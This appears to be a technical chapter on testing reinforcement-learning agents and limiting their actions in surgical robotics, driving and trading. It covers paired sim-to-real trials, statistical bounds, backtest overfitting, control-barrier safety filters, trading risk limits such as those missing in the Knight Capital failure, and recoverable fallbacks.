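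Moving a policy from simulated to real surgery is hard partly because simulated tissue doesn't look like real tissue, which is wet, reflects light and differs between patients. CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* describes a four-part system that handles most of these differences before the policy receives its input. *Visual parsing* uses large pretrained vision models to identify what is in the endoscope's image and how far away it is. A *perceptual regressor* converts the result into the quantities that the policy takes as input. The policy, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how to move the instrument. Finally, a conventional *visual servoing* controller guides the instrument into place, correcting its movement by comparing images with the target.

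Rowe and colleagues made a similar division when they retrained their driving policy's perception but not its planning. In both cases the simulator needs accurate geometry, but its visual appearance can be crude. The division also makes failures easier to trace, since an engineer can check whether the system located a blood vessel incorrectly or located it correctly but moved badly toward it.

In the live animal, the robot pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and placed clips on blood vessels, according to CUHK (2025). The university calls this the first test of several automated surgical tasks on a live animal, and says that performance stayed stable when the lighting and the look of the tissue changed. A live animal bleeds and breathes, unlike the organs in the SRT-H trials, so this is a harder test of whether a policy can cope with a moving scene. The announcement does not include the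 number of attempts or failures. The robot did only short tasks within an operation that surgeons were running, and the researchers see it as an assistant to the surgeon.

The system uses only the endoscope's images. The university presents this as an advantage because hospitals would not have to modify their instruments. It probably is an advantage for picking up gauze, where position is what matters, but the lack of a force sensor is a weakness for pulling tissue aside, because the camera does not show how hard the robot is pulling.

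Other surgical teams deal with such unknowns mainly through domain randomization, according to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review. The newest simulators run thousands of simulated operations in parallel and have cut training from weeks to hours, so a team can vary tissue stiffness, lighting and camera position together. The team still has to find out how stiff real tissue can be, and for diseased or scarred organs, someone has to measure the stiffness before the simulator can include it.

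## Testing the agent before release

Teams usually test a trained agent in four stages, starting with the cheapest. They first run it in simulated situations that were not in its training, then in ones chosen to be hard. Next they compare simulated trials with similar trials on real equipment. Finally they connect the agent to live inputs and record what it would do, while a human or an older system stays in control. Trading firms have no equivalent of a test track or a silicone organ, so they rely more on recorded data, which has its own statistical problems.

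### New situations and hard ones

Held-out simulation, the first stage, can show whether an agent learned the task or only its training examples, depending on how different the new situations are. *AI co-pilot bronchoscope robot* describes a policy that steers a camera through the lung's airways. The researchers tested it on an unseen simulated airway with 60 paths and wall textures copied from real clinical videos. A version trained on plain simulated images completed about 32% of the paths. Training on images altered to look more real raised this to 80%, and adding domain randomization raised it to 93%. A test with plain images would probably have hidden much of this difference.

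*Reinforcement learning for safe autonomous two-device navigation of cerebral vessels* tests an agent that steers a thin wire and a tube toward a blocked artery in the brain. The tests use simulated copies of real patients' vessels that the agent had not seen in training, which is much harder than a new starting point in a familiar vessel.

Other tests vary far less. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Expert Strategy for Autonomous Robotic Endovascular Intervention via Decoupled Procedural Execution*, report a success rate above 96% for a similar wire-steering agent. Their simulated tests used 50 episodes with identical starting conditions. This measures how consistent the agent is from that start, but not how it would do from another start or in another patient. Yao, Ban and colleagues (2025), in *Sim4EndoR*, ran only five simulated trials for each of two targets in their more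 realistic vessel model. The agent succeeded in all five trials for one target and four for the other. As with SRT-H's eight successes, so few trials cannot rule out a high failure rate.

Testing on hard scenarios finds failures with relatively little testing, but it doesn't measure how often those failures would happen in service. A driving agent that crashes in 5% of simulated emergencies will crash about once every 200,000 km if such emergencies arise every 10,000 km, but once every 20,000 km if they arise every 1,000 km. The team needs road data to find out how often they arise. It also needs new scenarios after each round of training, because the agent will do better on the ones it has practiced than on others.

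### Paired trials in the simulator and in reality

In a paired trial, the team runs the same policy on the same task in the simulator and on real equipment. The difference between the two success rates directly measures the sim-to-real gap.

Few surgical studies have measured the gap between an agent's performance in simulation and in reality. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review published in August 2026, covers 220 studies and identifies only seven with paired results from both settings. The gaps in success rate ranged from −10 to 50 percentage points, where a negative gap means the robot did better in reality. Explicit safety methods, such as training with a separate cost limit or formally proving that a policy avoids certain states, appeared in fewer than 3% of applied studies. The reviewers found no case of a reinforcement learning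 agent operating autonomously on a living human.

These are some of the individual results in the review's tables:

| Task | Success in simulation | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a guidewire to a target | 90% | 100% |
| Cutting rope or suture | Not given | 90–97.5% |
| Moving a point inside soft tissue | About 100% | About 73% |
| Pulling a soft sheet aside | 100% | 50% |

The review's range of −10 to 50 points rests on just two studies, the guidewire and the soft sheet. For the study of a point inside soft tissue, one table gives success rates and another gives only an error in millimeters. Another entry presented as paired, on steering a magnetic needle, compares two training methods. The 3% figure is the reviewers' estimate rather than a count, and one of their tables puts safe or constrained methods at roughly 5–10% of the field. The review's 220 references include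 guidelines and background reading, so the number of studies is unclear. The scarcity of paired results is a safer conclusion than any of the percentages.

In *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation* (Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues, 2024), an agent learned to grasp a sheet of simulated tissue and pull it aside to uncover a target, using only camera images. During training, a second network altered the simulated images to resemble real ones. By the end of training, the agent always succeeded in simulation, but with a real robot and a silicone sheet it succeeded from only 16 of 32 starting positions, a drop of 50 percentage points.

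To find the cause, Scheikl and colleagues also ran the real robot while giving the policy simulated images that followed the real gripper. A policy trained on unaltered images succeeded in all 32 trials, so differences in how the real arm moved were not enough to make it fail. The policy trained on altered images succeeded in 25. Most of the drop in success therefore seems to come from the images, although training on altered images also made the policy less able to cope with the real arm. This comparison can't reveal errors in how the simulated tissue stretches, because the policy received no images of the real sheet.

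The failures revealed another error in the simulator. The real gripper often pressed too hard on the sheet when it started farthest from the grasping point, and the simulator had allowed harder contact. A 50% success rate would be optimistic for an operation, because the camera, sheet and target were all in fixed, carefully measured positions during the test.

*SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger paired test. The robot takes over a retractor, a tool that holds a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. Its policy learned by imitating simulated demonstrations rather than from reward, but the same test would work for either kind of training. The team ran eight versions of the policy in 50 simulated trials each. Two surgeons then chose 50 positions on a model abdomen, and the team used photographs from two angles to re-create each position for every version. The table shows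 six of the eight versions. In the last column, success also required the tissue to stay in place when the surgeon let go.

| Version | Grasped in simulation | Grasped in reality | Held in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 94% | 90% | 78% |
| No practice with missing inputs | 96% | 88% | 68% |
| No practice at recovering from errors | 80% | 78% | 34% |
| Half the training data | 82% | 58% | 18% |
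| No smoothing of movements | 86% | 54% | 42% |
| Background left in the images | 88% | 22% | 12% |

The version that saw the background ranked third of eight in simulation but last in reality, while the one with no recovery practice ranked last in simulation and third in reality. A team choosing among them by simulator results could have discarded a good version and kept a useless one. The definition of success also matters. The version without recovery practice grasped the tool in 78% of trials but kept the tissue in place in only 34%. The simulator contained no soft tissue, so it could not have directly measured whether the tissue stayed in place.

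Driving teams can do paired trials by re-creating a test-track maneuver in the simulator. A trading firm can enter orders it has already executed into the simulator and compare the predicted cost of each with what the client paid. If the simulator predicts 0.05% and clients paid 0.08%, an agent trained in it will probably trade too aggressively.

A trial on a real robot does not necessarily test safety. In *Adaptive Control of the Redundant Axis of a Surgical Robot*, Renedo-Alonso, Sánchez-Margallo and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to tilt a camera-holding robot arm away from nearby staff. They tried the agent on a real arm in a mock operating room but left safety validation to later work.

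### Running on live inputs without acting

In *shadow mode*, the agent receives live inputs and chooses actions, but nothing carries them out. A person drives the car, trades the shares or performs the operation, and the team compares the agent's choices with the person's. This exposes the agent to real glare, late prices and unusual anatomy at almost no risk. It also shows how often the agent would leave its operating domain.

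Shadow mode is also a good test of speed, because a team can measure the network's computing time on the computer that the robot will use. The surgical review cites experiments in which delays of 100 to 150 milliseconds made remote surgery much harder. It also notes that studies of surgical reinforcement learning have not formally checked their networks' computing time against the relevant standard.

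However, the agent's decisions in shadow mode are never carried out, so they don't affect what it observes next. For example, an agent might choose to brake half a second later than the human driver at every stop. Because the human brakes on time, the agent's next input shows a car at a safe distance, and the log records only a small disagreement. Shadow mode therefore doesn't show how one error would lead to the next if the agent were driving. In trading, a shadow order never enters the market, so the test can't show whether it would have filled or how far it would have moved the price. In surgery, the instrument never pulls as the agent proposes, so the force sensor can't measure the effect of that pull.

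When the agent and a person disagree, the agent isn't always wrong, so someone has to review a sample of disagreements to find out who was right. The team should also review some cases where the two agree, because both can miss the same hazard.

### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and trials are independent, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

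$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the *rule of three*, a tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. The same rule works for distance. The improved model in *World Engine* drove 200 km without an intervention, so the upper bound on its intervention rate is one per 67 km. The base model had needed only one intervention. If the two models were equally good and only one intervention occurred, it would fall to the base model half the time, so the road test is very weak evidence of an improvement.

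Measuring the rate of serious crashes takes far more driving. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that an agent's rate is below one per 100 million, a company would have to test it for 300 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take almost 14 years to cover that distance. Waymo's 200 million driverless miles would not be enough, even if none of them involved a death.

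Strictly, the count of test miles starts again whenever the company changes the software, because a new version may have new faults. The test conditions must also resemble those the agent will drive in, since 300 million miles in sunny suburbs reveal little about how it handles snow. Companies also count milder events, which happen more often and so take fewer miles to measure. If injuries happen once per million miles, three million miles without an injury are enough to show a rate no worse than that. But an agent with few minor crashes could still have an unusual fault that causes deadly ones.

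### Testing rare events more often

When a simulator stages dangerous situations more often than they happen on the road, testers can correct for this in the calculation. Write $f(x)$ for the probability of situation $x$ on the road and $q(x)$ for its probability in the test. The crash probability on the road is then

$$\Pr(\text{crash})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

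where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{crash}}(x)$ is 1 if the agent crashes and 0 otherwise. The method is called *importance sampling*. The fraction is a weight that makes each crash in the test count for less if the test stages that situation more often than it happens on the road.

Suppose another car cuts in very close in one of every 10,000 merges, and the agent crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise. Its crash rate is one per million merges. To estimate this rate to within about 10%, a team that simulates ordinary merges needs around 100 million of them. If the team simulates only close cut-ins and weights each crash by 1/10,000, it needs around 10,000 simulations.

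Most of the reduction in testing comes from assuming that the agent never crashes in ordinary merges. If the team tests 10,000 ordinary merges and sees no crash, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one crash per 3,300 merges, which is 300 times the rate the team was trying to measure. The team therefore needs other evidence that ordinary merges are safe, such as a long record on the road.

The estimate also depends on the assumed frequency of close cut-ins. If they occur in three of every 10,000 merges rather than the assumed one, the true crash rate is three times the estimate. If simulated drivers brake to avoid a crash more readily than real ones do, the estimate will be too low however many merges the team simulates.

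### The best of many backtests

A backtest tests a trading policy on recorded market data. Researchers often summarize the result with a test statistic, the average return divided by its standard error. For a policy with no real advantage, this statistic has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and it exceeds 2 only about 2% of the time. A value above 2 therefore looks like good evidence that the policy has a real advantage.

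However, if a team tests 100 worthless strategies and keeps the best, that strategy has an expected test statistic of about 2.5. The chance that at least one of the 100 exceeds 2 is about 90%. In four years of data, a test statistic of 2.5 corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.25, which would attract many investors. But the strategy will earn nothing, on average, when the firm starts to use it. This problem is called *backtest overfitting*.

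Deep reinforcement learning makes it easy to run 100 backtests without noticing. Five reward functions, two sets of inputs and ten training runs of each combination produce 100 policies. To keep the chance of a false discovery near 5%, the team would have to require a test statistic of about 3.3 instead of the usual threshold. The correct threshold is somewhat lower if the policies behave alike, because the team has made fewer than 100 independent attempts.

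The best protection is to set aside a final period of data and use it only once, after choosing the policy. If the team looks at the result, adjusts the reward and tries again, it is using the final period to choose the policy. Information from the future can also leak in through the agent's inputs. A language model that scores news from 2023 may have learned what happened next from articles that no trader could have read at the time.

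### Judging a new policy from old records

In a plain backtest, the market doesn't react to the agent. *Off-policy evaluation* avoids this problem by using the results of actions that an earlier policy really took. It gives more weight to records in which the earlier policy acted as the new one would. With $N$ recorded episodes of $T$ steps each, the basic estimate of the new policy's value is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}G_i\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})}$$

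where $G_i$ is the return of episode $i$. This is importance sampling again, with actions in place of traffic situations. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a recorded action, that step doubles the weight of the episode.

An episode's weight is the product of the ratios at each step, which makes the method unreliable for long episodes. Suppose that at every step the new policy always takes the action that the old policy took five times out of six. Each matching step then has a ratio of 1.2, and after 50 matching steps the weight is $1.2^{50}$, or about 9,100. A single step that doesn't match makes the weight zero. Only about one episode in 9,100 matches throughout, so a firm with 1,000 recorded orders has a 90% chance of finding no matches and estimating the policy's value as zero. If one order matches, it alone determines the estimate.

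Analysts can limit the largest weights, but this biases the result toward the old policy. They can also train a model to predict returns and use the weights only to correct its errors. This usually gives a steadier estimate, although the corrections are still large if the model is poor. Off-policy evaluation works best when the agent makes few decisions, such as choosing one of three trading styles at the start of an order.

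Two further conditions are hard to meet outside trading. The old policy must sometimes have taken the actions that the new one would take, and the records must contain everything that influenced the old policy's choices. A trading algorithm can log the exact probability of each action, but a surgeon can't. The surgeon may also have pulled more gently because of bleeding that the data don't show. Gentle pulling would then look dangerous in the records because it happened mostly in difficult cases.

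### When the future has more crises than the past

Even a backtest without overfitting can mislead if the test period was unusually calm. Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, analyzes this for a market that switches between a calm regime and a crisis. Let $k_{\text{train}}$ be the share of crisis days in the training data and $k_{\text{future}}$ the share in the future. If a model's error rate is $R_0$ on calm days and $R_1$ in a crisis, then

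$$R_{\text{future}}-R_{\text{train}}=(k_{\text{future}}-k_{\text{train}})(R_1-R_0)$$

This follows from writing each overall error rate as an average of $R_0$ and $R_1$. Suppose a model that predicts whether prices will rise or fall is wrong on 45% of calm days and 60% of crisis days. If 10% of the training days were crisis days, its overall error rate is 46.5%, slightly better than guessing. If 40% of future days are crisis days, the same model's error rate rises to 51%, which is worse than guessing.

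Poudel then derives an upper bound on the future error rate. Besides the measured error and the usual allowance for limited data, it contains a penalty for mismatch:

$$|k_{\text{future}}-k_{\text{train}}|\,(D+\lambda)$$

Here $D$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily models of the chosen type can tell calm inputs from crisis inputs. The term $\lambda$ is the lowest total error that a single such model can achieve across the two regimes. Poudel also proves that a guarantee must include a mismatch penalty if it has to hold for every future crisis probability that fits what the model's users know. For example, when all the training data are calm, the model could be in either of two markets that are identical in calm times but need opposite predictions in a crisis, and no amount of calm data will reveal which one it is.

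Long-lasting regimes also make a long record less informative. Suppose a calm day has a 1% chance of being followed by a crisis day, and a crisis day has a 4% chance of being followed by a calm one. Poudel's formula then guarantees only about nine nearly independent blocks of data in 2,000 trading days (about eight years).

The theory assumes that the market has exactly two regimes, is calm now, and behaves the same way every time a regime returns. It covers models that make right-or-wrong predictions, not agents whose trades affect the market. A tester can still use the first formula for an agent's average loss per episode if each episode falls within one regime and the average loss within each regime stays constant.

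Poudel tested the penalty on ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025, training on eight years at a time and testing on the next two. When Poudel calculated the penalty using the actual share of crisis days in the test period, its correlation with the change in error rate was 0.729. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same difference in crisis shares enters both quantities. Using only information available before the test period, the correlation fell to 0.084, indistinguishable from zero. The formula can help a firm explain a loss afterwards or calculate what a crisis would cost, but it can't predict when a crisis will come.

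### What to demand in each sector

A tester of a driving agent should ask the supplier how far the exact software version being supplied has driven, along with a record of every intervention and the resulting upper bound on the failure rate. The supplier should run its simulated tests on the car's own computer. For each kind of hard scenario, the supplier should state how often it occurs on the road and the source of that figure. The supplier should also re-create real incidents in the simulator. If the simulated car avoids a crash that the real one had, the simulator is missing something important.

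In trading, the tester should ask how many policies the team tried, including those it abandoned, and insist on a final test using a period of data that nobody used to choose among them. The team should report results for calm and crisis periods separately, so that the tester can recalculate the average for a future with more crises. The team should also repeat the backtest with twice the assumed effect of each trade on the price. If the profit disappears, it depended on an estimate of that effect, which few firms can check well. A shadow run should then include some of the busiest days of the year, when late data and slow computers are most likely to cause trouble.

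A surgical tester should ask for paired trials and a count of every attempt, including those the team stopped early. To show that an agent tears tissue in fewer than 1% of cases, the team needs about 300 trials without a tear. These trials should involve many different organs, because 300 pulls on one organ mostly test that organ. The team should report results from several training runs, as fewer than 20% of the studies in the surgical review did. It should also record the highest force in each trial and whether the task succeeded. A surgeon should examine the tissue after every trial, because the review cites evidence that common performance measures in robotic surgery rarely correlate with patient outcomes such as blood loss.

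## Limiting what the agent can do

A safety constraint in training makes dangerous actions rarer, but it doesn't block any particular one. A *safety filter*, also called a shield, checks each action before it reaches the brakes, the exchange or the surgical instrument. It can be much simpler than the policy because it only has to detect danger. But it has to predict what each action will do, and its predictions can be wrong in the same ways as a simulator's.

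### How a safety filter works

At every step, the policy proposes an action $a_\pi$ and a model predicts the state that would follow. A function $h$ then scores the predicted state. The score is zero or more if the state is safe, and it grows with the distance from danger. If the score is high enough, the action goes ahead unchanged. If it is too low, the filter substitutes the closest action that passes:

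$$a_{\text{safe}}=\arg\min_{a\in A}\;\|a-a_\pi\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad h\bigl(f(s,a)\bigr)\;\ge\;(1-\kappa)\,h(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ contains every action the machine can physically carry out, and $f(s,a)$ is the predicted next state. The inequality is the *discrete control barrier condition*, and $h$ is a *control barrier function*. The number $\kappa$, above 0 and at most 1, sets what fraction of the remaining margin the agent may use up in one step, so $\kappa=0.1$ allows a tenth. If $h$ starts at zero or above and the condition holds at every step, $h$ never becomes negative. This guarantee requires that $f$ is correct and that some action always satisfies the condition.

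In car following, $h$ can be the gap to the vehicle ahead minus the distance the car needs to stop. Suppose that vehicle has hit something and stopped dead. With gap $d$, speed $v$, a half-second delay before the brakes take full effect, and maximum braking $b$,

$$h=d-\left(0.5\,v+\frac{v^2}{2b}\right)$$

At 20 m/s (45 mph) with $b=6$ m/s², the car needs about 43 meters to stop, 10 for the delay and 33 for braking. A gap of 60 meters leaves a margin of 16.7 meters. With ten decisions a second and $\kappa=0.1$, the margin must be at least 15.0 meters after the next step. Holding speed would reduce it to 14.7 meters, so if the policy proposes that, the filter substitutes gentle braking of about 0.9 m/s². If the policy proposes braking at 2 m/s², the filter changes nothing.

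Changing an unsafe action to the closest safe one is called projection. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from masking and replacement. Masking removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, while replacement switches to another safe action, such as one from a backup controller. They warn that a filter that steps in only at the last moment can make the agent swing back and forth at the edge of the safe region, or get stuck and never finish its task. Their own filter looks several steps ahead and picks the safe action with the best predicted outcome, though they tested it only in small grid worlds.

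### When the filter has the wrong friction

If wet leaves halve the available braking to 3 m/s², the car needs about 77 meters to stop. At a gap of 60 meters, a filter built for 6 m/s² still computes a margin of 16.7 meters, but the true margin is −16.7 meters. Even if the car braked as hard as it could from that moment, it would hit the stopped vehicle at 10 m/s (22 mph). The filter would allow gentle braking instead, because its condition still holds in the model.

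The simplest remedy is to plan for the worst case, which here means assuming that the car can brake at only 3 m/s² on every road. The car then keeps a 77-meter gap even in dry weather. If every car did this at this speed, a lane would carry about 900 cars an hour instead of 1,500. In mixed traffic, other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the car would have to brake each time.

A filter can also start with a wide margin and narrow it as it learns. In *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026), a simulated cruise control learns the car's unknown air and rolling resistance, and can then use accelerations that a worst-case filter would forbid. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) reports that worst-case methods also kept a simulated car safe, but reacted later and had to brake harder than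 its adaptive method. Tire friction is more difficult to learn than air resistance, because a car that has only driven gently has almost no data on how hard it can brake.

*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety filter that does not need an accurate friction estimate. The filter compares the car's actual movements with those of a simple model and uses conditional value at risk to set its margin from the worst differences. The resulting guarantee is only a probability for each step, and even a tiny risk per step adds up quickly at ten steps a second.

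The behavior of the vehicle ahead is also uncertain. *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026) sets the margin from recorded samples of how that vehicle accelerates and brakes, without assuming a formula for their distribution. Such methods rely on the fact that if someone has recorded 99 braking events, and the next one comes from the same source, there is only a 1% chance that it will be harder than all of them. In the simulations, the samples and the test traffic came from the same source, but a filter calibrated in summer traffic has no such guarantee in winter.

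### A test on simulated patients

A study of insulin dosing measured how well safety limits from training carry over to new patients and how much a filter helps. It used simulated patients and no robots, but the problem is similar because patients differ in ways the agent cannot observe.

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) compared eight algorithms that train with a separate cost limit. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals to a simulated patient, who may reject them. Each policy trained on a single patient, one day at a time, and then treated nine others of the same age group and diabetes type for seven days at a time. The main measure was time in range, the share of time that blood glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL.

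When each policy was tested on the patient it had trained on, seven of the eight algorithms met their limits, keeping glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time against a target of 80%. On new patients, time in range fell to between 74% and 78% for these seven, and a separate index of clinical risk rose above its limit of 5. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, kept glucose in range less than 40% of the time in both groups.

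The filter pairs each of the policy's highest-rated doses with every meal option and uses a neural network to predict the patient's glucose for each pair. The network adapts to each patient by reweighting a set of learned glucose patterns to fit recent readings. The filter makes an action less likely if the predicted glucose falls below 80 mg/dL, which leaves a margin of 10 above the lower clinical limit, or if it comes too close to the upper limit. If glucose is already below 60, the filter blocks insulin and recommends sugar.

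The table shows time in range on new patients for two of the stronger algorithms. PPO-Lag combines PPO with the Lagrangian method, and CPO restricts each training update so the expected cost stays within the budget.

| Patients | CPO alone | CPO with filter | PPO-Lag alone | PPO-Lag with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1, with pump | 80.8% | 85.5% | 77.5% | 85.6% |
| Type 2, with pump | 81.5% | 95.1% | 78.8% | 93.0% |
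| Type 2, no pump | 74.9% | 80.0% | 77.3% | 81.8% |

The gains of 13 to 14 percentage points highlighted in the abstract, or more than three extra hours in range per day, were in type 2 patients with a pump. The other two groups gained four to eight points. For patients without a pump, the filter also made glucose more variable under three algorithms, including PPO-Lag.

A filter that used fixed rules instead of predictions often made matters worse. It overcorrected high glucose, which caused low glucose, and then recommended food, which restarted the cycle. The predictive filter did little to improve PCPO, because the filter can only choose among actions to which the policy already assigns high probability.

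It also makes unsafe actions less likely without ruling them out. Kwon and colleagues switch the prediction off when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, because small errors in that range made the filter overreact. The prediction network was trained and tested on the same simulator, so the results are probably too optimistic. An unannounced meal or sudden stress could make its forecasts wrong.

### Keeping a surgical instrument out of forbidden zones

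A surgical filter can mark a blood vessel as a no-go zone. If the zone is a sphere with center $c$ and radius $r$, and the instrument's tip is at $x$, a suitable barrier function is $h=\|x-c\|^2-r^2$, which becomes negative when the tip enters the sphere. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, used zones of this kind with a learned model of how the robot moves. To allow for the model's errors, they subtract a margin from its prediction:

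$$\dot h_{\text{model}}(s,a)-\left|\frac{dh}{ds}\right|E\;\ge\;-k\,h(s)$$

Here $\dot h_{\text{model}}$ is the predicted rate of change of $h$, $E$ is the largest measured error in the model's predicted speeds, and $|dh/ds|$ converts that error into an error in $h$. The gain $k$ plays the same role as $\kappa$ in the discrete version. Raising $k$ from 5 to 25 roughly halved the average distance the robot kept from the zone. Because the model is reliable only near its training data, a second barrier keeps the robot close to positions from the demonstrations.

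In simulation, a reinforcement learning policy for picking up a needle hit a cylindrical zone in 98% of trials and never finished the task without a collision. With the filter, it had no collisions and succeeded in 87% of trials. The policy had not learned to avoid the zone, which lay across its direct path, so the comparison shows that the filter works but does not measure how dangerous the policy would otherwise be. On a real da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a common surgical robot, the unfiltered policy entered the zone in all ten trials. The filtered policy never entered it, but ten trials without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

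The filter sometimes prevented collisions but also kept the robot from completing the task. A policy trained by imitation picked up the needle in 99% of trials, ignoring collisions. With the filter and the same cylinder, it collided in 5% of trials but completed the task safely in only 12%. Other combinations of policy and task still had collisions in up to 18% of trials, even though Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts safe will stay safe. The proof assumes that the model's error never exceeds $E$, but the largest error in a set of trial runs doesn't establish that limit.

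The researchers also placed the zones by hand in fixed positions. In a patient, a vessel shifts with every breath, and the system would first have to find it in the camera image. Limiting position also does not limit force, so an instrument can stay well outside the zone and still tear the tissue it is holding. A retraction agent therefore needs a second barrier based on measured force.

### Limits on a trading agent

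Trading firms already have to use filters, though the rules call them by other names. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires maximum order values and price collars, which block orders priced outside a set range. Its section on *Resilience of Trading Systems* also requires limits on the number of shares in an order and on how many messages a firm sends. These checks don't need a model of the market, so errors in what the agent has learned can't affect them.

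Checks on single orders miss harm that builds up over many small ones, so firms also limit the total position, counting orders that have not yet filled. Suppose an agent may hold 100,000 shares, has 40,000, and has open orders to buy another 50,000. The filter should reject a new order to buy 20,000, because the agent would hold 110,000 if every order filled. Firms can limit losses in a similar way. If the daily loss limit is $1 million, the agent has already lost $700,000, and its current positions could plausibly lose another $250,000, the filter should block new orders that add more than $50,000 of risk. It should still allow orders that reduce the position, or the agent will be unable to close it.

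A failure at Knight Capital, a large US broker, showed in 2012 what can happen without such checks. Its order router was ordinary software, not a learning agent, but a faulty policy could cause the same failure. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US securities regulator's order in the case, describes how a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. On August 1, the new type of order activated a function on that server that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function no longer registered when a customer's order was complete, so it kept sending more orders.

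In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with unintended positions of about $3.5 billion long and $3.15 billion short, and eventually lost more than $460 million on them.

The average trade was about 100 shares, so a limit on order size would not have stopped the router. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions collected, but nothing connected that limit to the router. At that morning's average rate, the account would have reached it in about a second. Staff watched the positions grow on a screen that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The firm had no procedure for halting the router. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that worked, which activated the old function there too. Knight's systems had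 sent 97 automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

A stop switch would have helped, and European rules now require one. The European Commission defines this "kill functionality" as the ability to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, adds that the firm should be able to do this with a single decision. But canceling orders does not reverse trades that have already happened. Even if Knight had pressed such a switch at the end of the 45 minutes, it would still have held $6.65 billion of unwanted positions, and a move of 1% against all of them would have cost $66.5 million.

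### When stopping is not safe

The barrier function for car following compares the gap with the stopping distance, so it accounts for what the car can do next. A filter that only required a gap of five meters would let the car drive at 20 m/s until it was six meters from the stopped vehicle, by which point no action could prevent a crash. An action is *recoverable* if it leaves the agent a way to stay safe afterwards.

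Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, measured how much this matters for a four-legged robot that walks between obstacles. Before each action, their filter simulates the robot coming to a stop and checks 120 distances at each of 20 moments. It merges the resulting 2,400 conditions into one, which cuts the computing time from about 31 milliseconds to 2.5. They trained the robot with the filter on, then tested it in three simulated layouts, each less like the training maps than the one before.

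| Method | Low shift | Medium shift | High shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 34% | 21% | 17% |
| Filter for current safety only | 69% | 48% | 34% |
| Filter for recoverability | 99% | 89% | 61% |

The figures are success rates. Recoverability helped at every level, but under high shift the robot still failed in 39% of runs. In 30 trials on each of two real courses, it succeeded 73% and 77% of the time, compared with at most 63% and 17% for the other methods tested there. The mathematical guarantee covers a simplified model of the robot that updates continuously, but the real robot chooses an action only ten times a second.

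Cinun and Hu also found that training has to account for how the filter changes each action. When they left this out of the policy update, success under high shift fell from 61% to 6%. But penalizing the agent for needing correction made it less successful under medium and high shift.

In this experiment the fallback was always to stop, which works when the obstacles stand still. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Library CBF*, simulated a car driving onto black ice at 10 m/s with one or two obstacles on it. Filters whose only fallback was braking failed in 62% to 78% of 100 trials, because the car could not stop in time. A filter that could also change lanes to either side or continue as planned had no failures. In another simulation, a hospital robot met stretchers that filled the corridor and moved faster than it could. Stopping would have left it in their way. A filter that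 could send the robot into a nearby room succeeded in 86% of 100 cases, while filters that could only back it up along the corridor succeeded in at most 14%.

These experiments also suggest that the smallest correction is not always the best. With the same set of fallbacks, a version that picked the one that changed the policy's action least succeeded in only 1% of the hospital cases. It tended to let the robot continue until there was no time left to leave the corridor. The better version first picked the fallback that left the widest choice of actions, then made the smallest change. On the ice, a slower filter that also favored small corrections had no failures, so the result depends on the rest of the design.

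A car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. A driver approaching from behind at 25 m/s (56 mph) who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs about 90 meters to stop on a dry road. If a bend hides the stopped car until the driver is 60 meters away, a crash is likely unless the driver can swerve. The fallback should be to reach the shoulder or the next exit at reduced speed. The car also has to keep enough working sensors and computing power to get there, and the filter should have advance data on which stretches of road have no shoulder.

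A trading agent that stops may leave its firm exposed to losses. Suppose it buys $10 million of shares and intends to sell index futures worth the same amount, so that a general fall in the market costs the firm nothing. If someone stops the agent between the two trades, a 3% fall costs $300,000. Selling all the shares at once would remove the risk but push down the price. The European Commission requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have other arrangements for managing open orders and positions. A simple rule could complete the hedge and then sell the shares in small pieces while a trader watches.

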